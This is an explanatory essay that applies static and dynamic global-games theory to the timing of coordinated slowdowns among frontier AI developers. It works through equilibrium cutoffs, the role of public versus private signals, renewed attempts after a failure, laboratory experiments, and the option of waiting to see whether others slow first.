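# Dynamic global games and the timing of coordinated AI slowdowns

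## Slowing down as a coordination problem under uncertainty

A coordinated slowdown is a cut in the pace of frontier AI development, with enough developers taking part to sustain it. Frontier developers are the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI systems. Much of the interest in slowing down comes from the prospect that AI will do a growing share of the research behind its own successors, so that each advance speeds up the next. Acceleration evidence is any observation that bears on whether this is happening, such as the share of a laboratory's experiments run by AI agents, or a larger than expected improvement from one model generation to the next. This evidence arrives in stages, and because much of it originates inside the companies, no two developers see quite the same evidence.

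Some AI developers have said that they would slow down if the others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents an economic model of risky research, opens with this exchange. A developer willing to slow down if the others do has to judge how fast AI is advancing and what its rivals will do, and the rivals' choices depend on evidence that the developer cannot see.

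Economists study problems of this kind with global games, which are coordination games where each player gets their own noisy signal of a fact that affects everyone's payoffs. Van Damme and Carlsson's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) introduced the idea, and its best-known uses are models of currency attacks, bank runs and debt crises. In dynamic global games, players can act more than once and learn between chances to act. The one-shot version contains most of the ideas used in the dynamic models.

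### Two developers

Suppose two developers each choose to slow or to race, and a slowdown holds only if both join. A slowdown that holds is worth 1 to each developer. A developer that slows loses c, which stands for the revenue, staff and market position it gives up. A developer that races gets 0. Each cell of the table lists developer A's payoff first, then developer B's.

| | B slows | B races |
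|---|---|---|
| A slows | 1 − c, 1 − c | −c, 0 |
| A races | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

Take c = 0.3. If B slows, A gets 0.7 from slowing and nothing from racing, so A should slow. If B races, A loses 0.3 by slowing alone, so A should race. The players' decisions to slow are strategic complements, meaning that slowing becomes more attractive as more players do it.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. If neither developer randomizes, this game has two equilibria, one where both slow and one where both race. Both developers prefer the one where they slow, but they cannot tell from the table which one they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust between them would not help.

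If the cost c is below 0, slowing is best for a developer even if its rival races, perhaps because its next model would be too dangerous to sell. If c is above 1, racing is best even if the rival slows. These ranges are the dominance regions, the values of the uncertain fact at which one action is best whatever the others do. If c is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which both developers slow and one in which both race.

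Risk dominance is one way to choose between the two equilibria. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the best one for a player who expects half of the others to take it. With one rival, this means a 50% chance that the rival slows, so slowing has an expected payoff of ½ − c. Slowing is therefore risk-dominant when c is below ½, and racing is risk-dominant when c is above ½. At c = 0.7, both developers would still gain 0.3 from slowing together, but a developer that thought its rival equally likely to slow or race would race.

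All of this assumes that c is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public signal is information that all players have and know they all have, and it can create common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies. He said it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A private signal is information that only one player has. Its precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so higher precision means better information.

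Even very precise private signals change the game considerably. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through an example from van Damme and Carlsson with the same payoffs as the table, but with investing in place of slowing. Suppose each developer sees c plus a private error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and neither has any prior leaning about c. Slowing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the rival slows is greater than c.

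A developer whose signal is below 0 slows whatever it expects its rival to do. If a developer's signal is 0.1, the chance that its rival's signal is below 0, where the rival is certain to slow, is about 24 percent. That exceeds the expected cost of 0.1, so this developer slows too, as does a developer with any signal up to about 0.148. Each developer then knows that the other will slow at any signal below 0.148, and repeating the calculation raises the boundary to 0.245, then to 0.314, then to 0.363, and on towards 0.5. Likewise, a developer whose signal is above 1 is certain to race, and the same reasoning lowers the boundary for racing to 0.852, then to 0.755, and on towards 0.5. The only remaining strategy is to slow if the signal is below 0.5 and race if it is above. Smaller errors in the signals make the steps shorter but don't change the end point.

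Noise rules out the second equilibrium. Developers always slow at one end of the scale and always race at the other, so there must be a signal in between at which a developer switches. A developer that receives exactly that signal cannot tell whether its rival's signal is slightly higher or slightly lower, so it must give even odds to the rival slowing. At even odds it is indifferent only if c is ½, so no other switching point is consistent. This argument does not apply when c is common knowledge, because neither developer is ever unsure which side of the switching point its rival is on. At c = 0.3, for example, it is then equally consistent for both to expect slowing or for both to expect racing.

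Van Damme and Carlsson proved the general result that, in games with two players and two actions, players must end up at the risk-dominant outcome as the noise vanishes. For a slowdown, this means that both developers race whenever c is between ½ and 1, even though both would be better off slowing together.

### Many developers and a threshold

The main model below is the one-period game that *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) starts from. Players in that game choose whether to attack a status quo, such as a currency peg, which falls if enough of them do. Here the race is the status quo and slowing is the attack. A very large number of small developers each choose to slow or race. The cost c is now known to all and lies between 0 and 1. The uncertain fact, or fundamental, is θ, the share of developers that must slow for the slowdown to hold.

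A developer's payoff is 0 if it races, 1 − c if it slows and the slowdown holds, and −c if it slows and the slowdown fails. It therefore slows if it thinks the probability that the slowdown will hold is at least c.

If everyone knows θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there are again two equilibria. Either everyone slows down and the slowdown holds, or no one does and it fails. If θ is 0 or less, the slowdown holds no matter who joins, and slowing down is the dominant choice. If θ is above 1, the slowdown fails even if everyone joins.

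Now suppose that nobody knows θ. All developers start from the same prior, a normal distribution with mean z and precision α. Each then gets a private signal x equal to θ plus a normal error, with precision β. An equilibrium consists of two cutoffs: a developer slows if its signal is at or below x*, and the slowdown holds if θ is at or below θ*. Two conditions tie the cutoffs together. When θ is exactly θ*, the share of developers with signals below x* must be just enough, which gives

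θ* = Φ(√β (x* − θ*)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. And a developer whose signal is exactly x* must put the probability that the slowdown holds at c. Solving the condition on shares for x* and putting the result into the condition on beliefs leaves one equation in θ*:

α(θ* − z) − √β Φ⁻¹(θ*) = √(α + β) Φ⁻¹(c).

Each solution for θ* corresponds to one equilibrium. As θ* rises, the term with α raises the left side and the term with √β lowers it. The √β term falls most slowly at θ* = ½, where it falls at rate √(2πβ). If that rate is at least α, the left side decreases throughout and equals the right side exactly once. Angeletos and colleagues state the resulting condition, that there is a single equilibrium, whatever the prior mean, if and only if β ≥ α²/(2π).

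A prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 has α = 4, and the condition then holds as long as the private errors have a standard deviation of at most about 0.63, which is a loose requirement. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.1, α rises to 100 and the limit on the private errors falls to about 0.025. If the private errors instead have a standard deviation of 0.1, and c and the prior mean are both ½, the equation has three solutions, one just above 0, one at ½ and one just below 1. Developers then slow if they expect the highest solution and race if they expect the lowest, almost regardless of what they privately see.

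The prior acts as a public signal here, since every developer has it and knows that the others do. Good shared information lets developers predict one another, so their expectations can sustain either outcome. Morris and Shin use the same reasoning to explain why financial markets seem to overreact to announcements that state the obvious, because each listener also learns what the others have heard. A joint evaluation of AI acceleration that every developer has read could therefore make a slowdown possible where private evidence had ruled it out, or do the reverse.

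As private signals become very precise, the equation reduces to θ* = 1 − c. With c = 0.3, the slowdown holds whenever it needs fewer than 70 percent of developers, and with c = 0.8, only when it needs fewer than 20 percent. In this limit, nearly everyone slows when θ is below the cutoff and nearly no one does when it is above, so a small difference in θ can change the outcome from a full slowdown to none.

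The value 1 − c comes from the beliefs of a developer at the switching point. This developer doesn't know where its signal ranks among all the signals, so it considers every share of developers slowing, from none to all, equally likely. The chance that the share reaches θ is then 1 − θ, and slowing is worthwhile if 1 − θ is at least c, that is, if θ is at most 1 − c. This belief replaces the even odds in the two-developer game. Morris and Shin show that it also works as a rule of thumb across a wide class of such games. A player estimates the fundamental from its own signal, treats every level of participation by the others as equally likely, and chooses the best action given those beliefs. A player who follows this rule comes close to equilibrium play without working through the long chain of reasoning about what others think.

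The game has a single equilibrium when developers play it once, but it can again have several if they can retry and learn from a failed attempt.

### Reading the model as a choice for AI developers

No published work appears to apply global games, static or dynamic, to AI slowdowns, so their implications for AI developers are a matter of interpretation. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, review the formal models of AI races and mention no global game among them, and in both of their own models the firms know the hazard. The two closest models are mainly about disclosure, and each has two laboratories with private evidence. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, each laboratory has its own warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*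 (2026) concerns a laboratory whose verified warning about a hazard also reveals to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress.

In this interpretation, the players are the frontier developers, and slowing means a real cut in the pace of capability research. The payoff of 1 is what a developer gains when the slowdown buys time for safety work, c is what it gives up by taking part, and θ is the share of developers that has to join. Private signals are internal results, and the common prior is based on what everyone has read. The theorems apply to AI slowdowns only to the extent that these correspondences hold, and several of the correspondences are shaky.

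In the basic model θ is fixed and signals only reveal it, but a developer that sees its research agents improve may be learning about a fixed θ or watching θ change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates roughly that the feedback loops from AI to AI research are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that they appear to be strengthening. This suggests that θ is changing. If one laboratory with automated research could outrun all the others, acceleration raises θ, because nearly every laboratory has to join the slowdown for it to work. Acceleration may also move c in either direction, since a more dangerous race increases the benefit of restraint relative to what a developer gives up, while a faster race increases what it loses by pausing for a month. Stronger evidence of acceleration therefore does not necessarily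 make a slowdown more likely. Angeletos and colleagues keep θ fixed in their main model to isolate the effect of information, and let it change in an extension.

The assumption of strategic complements is open to more serious doubt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and some formal models do too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study two countries that can pursue human-level AI at a baseline or accelerated pace, and find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs exceed the advantage of arriving first. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that this game is a prisoner's dilemma for only part of its parameter range and a coordination game elsewhere. In the calibrated example in Gan's *Prizes,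 Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing laboratories get through the takeoff period in 18 months, and a common rule on research would extend it to 69 months. Restraint by one laboratory does not slow the race at all, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up. If that is right, one developer's decision to slow gives the others no extra reason to follow, and a global game is the wrong model.

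*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) identifies when each kind of game applies. Two states choose to race or to pause on the way to superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the harm from losing control, the gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about whether the technology is feasible. When the harm from losing control is high enough, both states pause. When it is low and the states are close together, both race. In a third region, called Trust, each wants to pause if the other does, and this is the only region where the game has the structure of the table above. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up, which cannot happen in a model with identical players.

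Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives some support to treating a slowdown as a coordination problem. In its model, two firms can race or keep pace with advancing safety research. Only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both outcomes are equilibria when it is intermediate, and only pacing is an equilibrium when it is high. The low and high ranges are the two dominance regions, and the intermediate range is the coordination range. The complements assumption is therefore reasonable in the intermediate range, though developers may well disagree about whether they are in it.

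In the basic game, a developer that keeps racing always gets 0, but it may also gain from the restraint of others. Suppose it gets b when the slowdown holds without it, because it enjoys the added safety and pulls ahead. Slowing is then worthwhile only if the slowdown holds with a probability of at least c/(1 − b), and with precise private signals the cutoff for θ falls from 1 − c to 1 − c/(1 − b). For c = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the cutoff falls from 0.7 to 0.4. Once b exceeds 1 − c, racing is the better choice even for a developer that is certain the slowdown will hold, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

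Finally, there are few frontier developers, and some are very large. In Morris and Shin's linear example, the number of players doesn't affect the cutoff, which is ½ for both two players and a continuum. But their payoffs rise smoothly with the share of others who join, whereas a slowdown with a threshold succeeds only if enough companies join. If five equal companies race and three must slow, one company's choice may decide whether the slowdown succeeds, which gives it a reason to slow that no small player has. If it expects three others to slow anyway, it may prefer to keep racing, and slowing then becomes less attractive as more companies do it.

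A small group can also talk. Katja Grace, in *An easy coordination problem*, names Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei as four people who say that AI poses a huge risk while racing to build it, and asks what would stop them from agreeing on a pause. Morris and Shin's analysis of talk between two players partly answers this. They add a small payoff δ that each player receives when the other cooperates, whatever it does itself. This changes neither player's best response. If δ is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which both players report their signals truthfully and reach the efficient outcome. If δ is positive, each player wants to persuade the other to cooperate even when it does not intend to cooperate itself, so fully truthful reporting is no longer an equilibrium, though their talk may still convey some information. Among AI developers δ is very likely positive,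 since a company benefits when a rival slows down, whether or not it does the same.

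## What developers learn when an attempt to slow down fails

Developers that try to slow down and fail are still competing a few months later, but they now have newer evidence and know that the last attempt was not enough. Angeletos and colleagues study this situation by letting the players of the one-period game try again as often as they like.

In each period, every developer chooses to slow or race. The game continues until the share of developers slowing reaches θ, which ends the race for good. θ is fixed, and nobody ever learns its exact value. Each period has the same payoffs as the one-period game.

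Before each choice, every developer receives a new private signal of θ. It can combine its signals into one weighted average without losing any information about θ. The precision of that average in period t, βₜ, is the sum of the precisions of the separate signals. βₜ grows without limit, so in the long run developers know θ almost exactly. Another assumption is that βₜ is always high enough for a one-period game played in period t to have a single equilibrium, so if several equilibria appear, repetition must be the cause.

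The only thing all developers observe is that the race continues. They do not see how many others slowed. One small developer cannot change whether the race continues, and its choice in one period does not affect its payoffs in later periods, so each developer makes the best choice for the current period.

### The first attempt

Play in period one is the same as in the one-period game, with a cutoff x₁* for the signal and a cutoff θ₁* for the fundamental. Some developers always try to slow down, because those whose signals suggest that θ is below 0 do so regardless of what they expect the others to do.

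Take a cost c of 0.5, a common prior with mean 1 and precision 1, and a first private signal of precision 1. This is a pessimistic prior. Developers start out giving even odds to θ being above 1, where a slowdown fails even if everyone joins. With these numbers, the equation for the one-period cutoff reduces to

θ₁* − 1 = Φ⁻¹(θ₁*),

and its solution is about 0.217. Developers slow if their signal is below about −0.57. If the slowdown needs half of all developers, so that θ is 0.5, only 14 percent of them slow and the attempt fails. Judged by the prior alone, the first attempt has a 22 percent chance of success.

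If an attempt to slow down fails, every developer learns that θ is above 0.217 and knows that all the others have learned it too. This rules out θ below 0, so no developer is certain to slow any more, however low its signals. A developer that expects all the others to race knows that the share slowing will be too small to succeed, so it races as well. Making no further attempt is therefore always an equilibrium after the first period.

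If the first attempt to slow down fails, developers won't try again without new evidence. The failure rules out values of θ below 0.217, so a second attempt would have to succeed at some higher values. But in period one, the developer at the switching point was only just willing to slow when the cutoff was 0.217, and at any higher cutoff it would have preferred to race. Now that it has ruled out the values of θ most favorable to a slowdown, it is even less willing to slow.

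### When another attempt becomes possible

New private evidence weakens this discouragement. A developer whose combined signals clearly indicate a θ of 0.35 learns little from the news that θ is above 0.217, because it had already concluded that. Its own evidence has also removed most of the influence of its pessimistic prior.

A later attempt in period t again has two cutoffs, xₜ* for the combined signal and θₜ* for the fundamental, and they must satisfy two conditions. The condition on shares carries over from the one-period game, with βₜ in place of β. In addition, a developer whose combined signal is exactly xₜ* must be indifferent, given that the race survived every earlier attempt:

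Pr(θ ≤ θₜ* | xₜ*, θ > θₜ₋₁*) = c.

This indifference condition differs from the earlier one only by the added knowledge that θ is above the previous cutoff. Written out with normal distributions, it becomes

1 − Φ(√(βₜ + α) (m − θₜ*)) / Φ(√(βₜ + α) (m − θₜ₋₁*)) = c,

where m = (βₜxₜ* + αz)/(βₜ + α) is the developer's estimate of θ from its signals and the prior. The denominator is the probability its signals and prior would give to θ being above the old cutoff. The numerator is the probability they would give to θ being above the new one. Their ratio is the chance that the race survives again, given that it has survived so far.

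Solving the condition on shares for xₜ* and substituting it into the indifference condition leaves one equation in θₜ*. Its left side, less c, is the expected payoff from slowing for the developer at the switching point. In the one-period game, this payoff falls steadily as the cutoff rises, so it crosses zero once. After a failed attempt, it first rises and then falls. If the new cutoff is barely above the old one, almost no values of θ lie between them, so the attempt is almost certain to fail and the payoff is close to −c. If the new cutoff is close to 1, nearly every developer has to join, and the payoff is again close to −c. If the payoff stays below zero in between, no attempt is possible in that period, but if it rises above zero, there are usually two possible cutoffs. There is a proof that the payoff rises and falls only once when the old cutoff is at least ½, and simulations suggest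 the same for lower values.

The lower of the two cutoffs is unstable. If developers expect slightly more participation than there would be at that cutoff, even more of them want to slow down, and expectations move towards the higher cutoff. If they expect slightly less, fewer want to slow down, and participation falls until the attempt fails.

Angeletos and colleagues turn this into a procedure that finds every equilibrium in which lower signals never make a developer less willing to slow:

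1. Solve the one-period equation for the first cutoff, θ₁*.
2. In period two, look for solutions above θ₁*. If there are none, nobody slows and the cutoff stays where it is. If there are some, either choose one as the new cutoff or let the period pass without an attempt.
3. Do the same in every later period, starting from the latest cutoff.

Each path through these choices is an equilibrium. The calculation stays manageable because the history of play affects it only through the latest cutoff. The procedure also works if the game ends at a fixed date.

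The table shows which new cutoffs are possible in the example after one failed attempt, for different levels of combined private precision. The last column gives the cutoff that would apply if developers with the same evidence were attempting a slowdown for the first time.

| Combined precision | Standard deviation of error | Possible cutoffs after a failed attempt | Cutoff with no earlier attempt |
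|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | none | 0.217 |
| 20 | 0.22 | none | 0.451 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.38 or 0.43 | 0.470 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 or 0.48 | 0.479 |

A second attempt is impossible until the precision of developers' private evidence reaches about 48, which takes 49 periods if each period brings one more signal as good as the first. At a precision of 20, developers attempting a slowdown for the first time would succeed whenever it needed 45 percent of them or fewer, but developers with the same private evidence who had already failed once would not try.

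At a precision of 50, there are three possibilities: developers make no attempt, make one that succeeds if θ is at most 0.38, or make one that succeeds if θ is at most 0.43. Someone who knew only the prior and the earlier failure would give even the larger attempt only about a 9 percent chance of success. If θ is 0.5, about 24 percent of developers slow down and the race continues.

### Optimistic and pessimistic starting beliefs

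Whether later attempts are possible depends on the prior mean z, the developers' shared first estimate of how many of them must slow down. The lower z is, the more optimistic the developers are about a slowdown.

Suppose the prior mean in the example is 0 instead of 1. The first cutoff is then about 0.783, so the first attempt succeeds in many more cases. If it fails, developers know that θ is above 0.783. But as private evidence accumulates, the prior loses influence, and the cutoff for developers without a history of failure moves towards 1 − c, which is 0.5. Even without an earlier failure, developers with precise evidence would not attempt a slowdown that needed more than half of them. The failure discourages them further, so they never try again.

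With a pessimistic prior, accumulating evidence instead makes developers more willing to slow down. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2004), in *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, an earlier version of the paper, explain that two influences then fade together. Developers give less weight to their pessimistic first estimate and to the fact that the race survived, both of which had discouraged them from slowing down.

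The paper's first theorem sets three thresholds for the prior mean. At or below the lowest, there is one equilibrium, with an attempt in period one and none afterwards. Between the lowest and middle thresholds, there are finitely many equilibria, possibly more than one, and in all of them attempts stop by some date. Above the middle threshold, there are infinitely many equilibria, because a second attempt eventually becomes possible and can then happen in any later period. Above the highest threshold, developers can make any number of further attempts after any date, because each failure leaves the cutoff below 1 − c and enough new evidence always makes another attempt possible.

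If the cost of slowing, c, is at most ½, the three thresholds are equal. With both precisions equal to 1 in the first period, they are 0.5 when c is 0.5 and about 0.92 when c is 0.3. When c is low, developers have to start out quite pessimistic for there to be later attempts, since otherwise the first attempt is so large that its failure rules out any later ones. When c is 0.8, the thresholds differ, at about −0.32, −0.15 and 0.20.

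The game can have infinitely many equilibria only if it can go on forever. If it ends at a fixed date, the number of equilibria is finite, but it can be made arbitrarily large by setting the date late enough. Two periods are enough for more than one equilibrium if the prior mean is above the middle threshold and the second period's evidence is precise enough.

Pessimism keeps later attempts at a slowdown alive, but that does not mean it helps the slowdown succeed. Suppose the slowdown needs 60 percent of developers. Optimistic developers, with a prior mean of 0, stop the race in period one. Pessimistic developers, with a prior mean of 1, never stop it, however often they try, because none of their attempts can succeed if more than 50 percent must join. The optimists make only one attempt, but it is much larger. For AI developers, the shared view of how many companies must join therefore matters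 most at the first serious attempt. If that attempt fails despite general optimism, private evidence collected afterwards cannot make up for it.

### Quiet phases and open phases

With a pessimistic prior, the game alternates between quiet and open phases. In a quiet phase, no equilibrium includes an attempt to slow down, and developers only gather evidence. In an open phase, an attempt is possible but not certain. Angeletos and colleagues call these phases tranquility and distress because they have financial crises in mind.

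A quiet phase always follows the largest attempt possible in a given period, and it lasts longer when private evidence arrives more slowly. Within a single period, slowing is more attractive when more developers do it. But if an attempt fails, the failure is more discouraging when more developers were willing to slow, and it leaves them less willing to slow in the next period.

In the worked example, suppose developers make their second attempt at a precision of 50 and it fails. If it was the smaller attempt, with a cutoff of 0.38, a third becomes possible at a precision of about 410. If it was the larger one, with a cutoff of 0.43, a third becomes possible only at about 1,350. By then, the standard deviation of a developer's error about the share needed is under 3 percentage points. Few real organizations could know so precisely how many of their rivals must slow down, so a third attempt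 is unlikely in practice.

The move from a quiet phase to an open one can be abrupt. Just below a precision of 48, nobody slows in the only equilibrium, but just above it, an attempt that succeeds at any θ up to about 0.4 becomes possible. A tiny improvement in the evidence might therefore be followed by a sudden large slowdown, or equally by no change, because developers in an open phase may go on expecting one another to race. In the basic game, no amount of private evidence makes a second attempt inevitable.

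The cost of slowing also affects how long a quiet phase lasts. Angeletos and colleagues discuss a central bank that raises interest rates to make attacks on its currency more expensive. This can keep speculators in a quiet phase, but the increase needed may grow as they become better informed, so the bank may only postpone a crisis. Someone who wants a slowdown could do the reverse and lower its cost. If the cost in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.45 after the first failure, a second attempt becomes possible at a precision of about 28 instead of 48. If it rises to 0.55, the required precision goes up to about 87. A government or investor that covered a tenth of what developers lose by slowing could therefore make a second attempt possible considerably sooner.

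Because so many equilibria exist, predictions that hold in all of them are especially useful. In the example, the race ends in period one if θ is at or below 0.217. If θ is above 0.5, the race survives in every equilibrium, although developers may attempt to slow any number of times and at many different dates. The paper describes this as a case where fundamentals can predict the eventual outcome but not the timing or number of attempts, and compares it with the common view that economists can tell which currencies will eventually be devalued but not when.

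The description fits less well when θ is between 0.217 and 0.5. In that range the race may end in a later attempt or go on forever, depending on which equilibrium developers are in, so knowing θ exactly would not be enough to predict the outcome. In the example, the prior gives this range a probability of only about 9 percent, compared with 22 percent for success in period one and 69 percent for a race that no attempt ends. The 69 percent includes 19 percentage points for θ between 0.5 and 1, where the slowdown would hold if everyone joined. Developers could coordinate on slowing in those cases if θ were common knowledge, but they cannot do so with private evidence, no matter how long they keep learning.

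### News that everyone sees

So far, all new evidence has been private. Suppose developers also see a public signal of θ in each period, such as a published evaluation or a government report. They then update the common prior every period, and its mean can fall as well as rise.

With public signals, any game of at least two periods has several equilibria, and this no longer depends on the prior mean, the precisions or the exact number of periods. Good enough news makes an attempt possible in any period, because every developer becomes more optimistic and knows that the others have too. But even very good news can't make a second attempt certain, because developers still know that θ is above the earlier cutoff and that a slowdown with no participants would fail. After a failed attempt, the news must be better than before to make another attempt possible.

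In the example, suppose that after the first failure each developer gets a second private signal of precision 1, and everyone also sees a public report of precision 1. A new attempt is possible immediately if the report's estimate of θ is about −1 or lower, which brings the updated common mean down to about 0. A report that favorable would have only about a 7 percent chance if θ were 0.5. But the attempt it permits would succeed at any θ up to roughly 0.75, well above the limit of 0.5 that applies when all new evidence is private. Private evidence must reach a precision of about 48 before any second attempt is possible, and that attempt succeeds only at θ up to about 0.4.

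For AI developers, this is a reason to distinguish evidence about acceleration that each company collects for itself from evidence that all of them see together. Shared evidence can end a quiet phase much sooner, but it can also prolong one, because a discouraging public report makes every developer more doubtful about the others as well as about θ.

Public news also limits what an outside observer can predict. An observer who knows θ but has not seen the news cannot be sure whether the race will end in a given period. After seeing the news, the observer can sometimes be sure that the race will continue through that period, but still cannot tell whether developers will attempt a slowdown.

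### When the required share changes

In the extension where the required share can change, the share needed in period t is θ plus a random shock drawn anew each period.

If everyone can see the shocks, they can also move the game between quiet and open phases. A shock that lowers the required share can make an attempt possible without any new evidence about θ, and one that raises the share can rule out an attempt again. A large enough favorable shock can make an attempt inevitable, because some developers will again slow whatever the others do. A new law that required most developers to slow might have this effect, since few of the others would then have to join voluntarily.

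Shocks that nobody sees have a different effect. After a failed slowdown, developers cannot be sure whether θ is high or the shock in that period was unfavorable. Very low values of θ are therefore unlikely but still possible, and a developer with very low signals may want to slow again even if it expects to be alone. For shocks of a given size, the second period then has a single equilibrium if private evidence is precise enough, as in the one-period game.

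If unseen shocks are small enough, every equilibrium of the game without shocks has a close counterpart, apart from borderline cases. In a quiet phase, at most a tiny attempt is then possible. But better evidence no longer works in only one direction. With small shocks, the second period has one equilibrium if private precision has hardly increased, several if it has increased moderately, and one again if it has become extremely high. Moderately better evidence reduces the weight of the earlier failure in developers' beliefs enough to make an attempt possible. Extremely precise evidence rules out all but one outcome, for the same reason as in the one-period game.

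How much a failed attempt discourages AI developers therefore depends on how fast the required share changes. If two attempts are a few months apart and little has changed, developers can learn a lot from the earlier failure. If a new generation of models has come out in between, or one company has pulled far ahead, they may learn very little from it about what a slowdown now requires. Angeletos and colleagues point to an earlier model by Morris and Shin as the extreme case. In that model, the strength of the status quo drifts at random, and everyone learns its current value at the end of each period. Past attempts then provide no additional information, and the game becomes a series of separate one-period games, each with a single equilibrium.

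AI developers would probably also have private evidence about the changes. This case is harder to analyze because the average of a developer's signals no longer contains everything it needs. The developer uses old signals to interpret old failures and new ones to estimate the present. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that a new group of players replaces the old one each period, and it finds the same pattern of equilibria when the changes are small. That assumption is a poor fit for a handful of long-lived companies with long memories.

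### Evidence from the laboratory

In the 2008 doctoral thesis *Essays in macroeconomics and experiments*, Shurchkov tested a two-stage version of the game with human subjects. Each subject played with 14 others and received a noisy private signal of the strength of a status quo, then decided whether to attack it. If the status quo survived, the subjects could attack again in a second stage. The experiment set the cost of attacking at 20, 50 and 60, for 20 rounds each. Subjects also reported how many of the other 14 they expected to attack, but they weren't paid for accuracy.

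The results matched the main predictions. Fewer subjects attacked when the status quo was stronger and when attacking cost more. A failed attack made subjects less willing to attack in the second stage, and new, more precise information made them more willing again. The effect of cost was relatively weak. For most strengths of the status quo, attacks were significantly smaller at a cost of 60 than at a cost of 20, but the differences between neighboring cost levels were too small to distinguish from chance.

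Subjects also attacked more often than the theory predicts. Shurchkov attributes this to their expecting more of the others to attack than equilibrium play implies. If developers behaved the same way, first attempts to slow down would be larger than in the worked example and succeed at higher values of θ. But this is weak evidence about AI companies, because the subjects played many short rounds for small stakes, whereas a company's board would be deciding about a large part of its revenue and would get very few tries.

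A second experiment in the thesis is more relevant to the difference between quiet and open phases. In it, an outsider with no information about the status quo made an announcement to the subjects. In theory, this should make no difference when there is only one equilibrium, but it may help players settle on one when there are several. The announcement had a significant effect only when several equilibria were possible, and it seemed to work by changing what subjects expected each other to do. Shurchkov (2016) likewise found in *Public announcements and coordination in dynamic global games* that such an announcement significantly changed the probability of a successful attack when theory allowed several equilibria.

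This suggests that the timing of public appeals to slow down matters. In an open phase, an appeal that contains no new evidence about AI, such as a joint statement by employees, could set off a slowdown by changing what developers expect of one another. In a quiet phase, the same appeal should have little effect, and its failure would not mean that appeals never work. People outside the laboratories cannot easily tell which phase developers are in, because they would need to know how precise each developer's private evidence is and how developers interpret the last failure.

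### Delay, visible rivals and large companies

In this game, waiting reduces payoffs only through ordinary discounting. A slowdown that holds in period 49 is worth as much to developers at that point as one that holds in period one is worth to them in period one. That is reasonable for speculators, who can attack a currency this year or next for a similar profit, but much less reasonable for AI developers, since a slowdown may come too late to have its intended effect. In the worked example, if private evidence arrives at one unit of precision per period and the opportunity closes after ten periods, the second attempt never happens. The game also assumes that a developer that slows in a failed attempt loses c only once and starts the next period level with everyone else.

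In the model, the game ends once a slowdown succeeds, so nobody has to monitor it and nobody can go back to racing. In reality, a developer deciding whether to join would also consider whether the others would still be slowing down a year later.

In the basic game, developers also cannot see how many others took part in an attempt. They know that it failed, but not whether it fell short by one company or by nearly all of them. In the worked example, the first attempt involves 14 percent of developers if θ is 0.5 and about 9 percent if it is 0.8, so anyone who could see how many took part would learn something about θ. In a further extension in the paper, players get noisy signals of the size of past attacks. The size of a failed attempt can then offset the discouragement from its failure, and another attempt may become possible immediately, without new outside evidence. Each attempt can reveal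 information that encourages the next. Frontier AI developers are few and closely watched, so this extension probably describes them better than the basic game does, at least for cuts that outsiders can observe, such as a delayed model release. A reduction in internal research would be easier to conceal.

Angeletos and colleagues also note that they leave out large players, such as the financier George Soros. In their game, every developer is too small to affect whether a slowdown holds, so none would slow to bring others along. A leading AI company might slow for that reason. If it did so openly, it would reduce the number of others needed and show them what it believed about θ, and either effect could end a quiet phase.

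## Waiting to see whether others slow first

In the basic repeated game, a developer has no reason to wait and watch the others, because it can see only that the race is continuing. If developers can see who has already slowed, waiting becomes attractive, because a developer can join a slowdown that is going well and stay out of one that is failing. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody goes first. Economic models reach different conclusions about whether the option to wait makes coordination easier or harder, mostly because they differ on how much a player loses by waiting and what a late mover can see.

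### Joining late at a price

In *Coordination and delay in global games*, Dasgupta (2007) gives the players of a one-period game a second chance to act. The earlier working paper, *Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (2001), sets out the full solution for investors deciding whether to back a risky project. If we apply the model to a slowdown, a developer can slow in period one, slow in period two or never slow, and it cannot reverse a decision to slow. If the slowdown holds, an early mover gets 1 − c and a late mover gets 1 − k − c, where k is the cost of delay. If the slowdown fails, both lose c. A developer that never slows gets 0.

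Each developer starts with a private signal of θ, the share of developers that must join. A developer that waits also sees, with a small private error, how many others slowed in period one, which is further evidence about θ.

Dasgupta considers only equilibria in which more favorable evidence never makes a developer less willing to slow, and finds exactly one if private signals are precise enough. As the errors in both kinds of signal vanish, the slowdown holds whenever θ is at most

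θ* = 1 − c² / ((c + k)(1 − k)).

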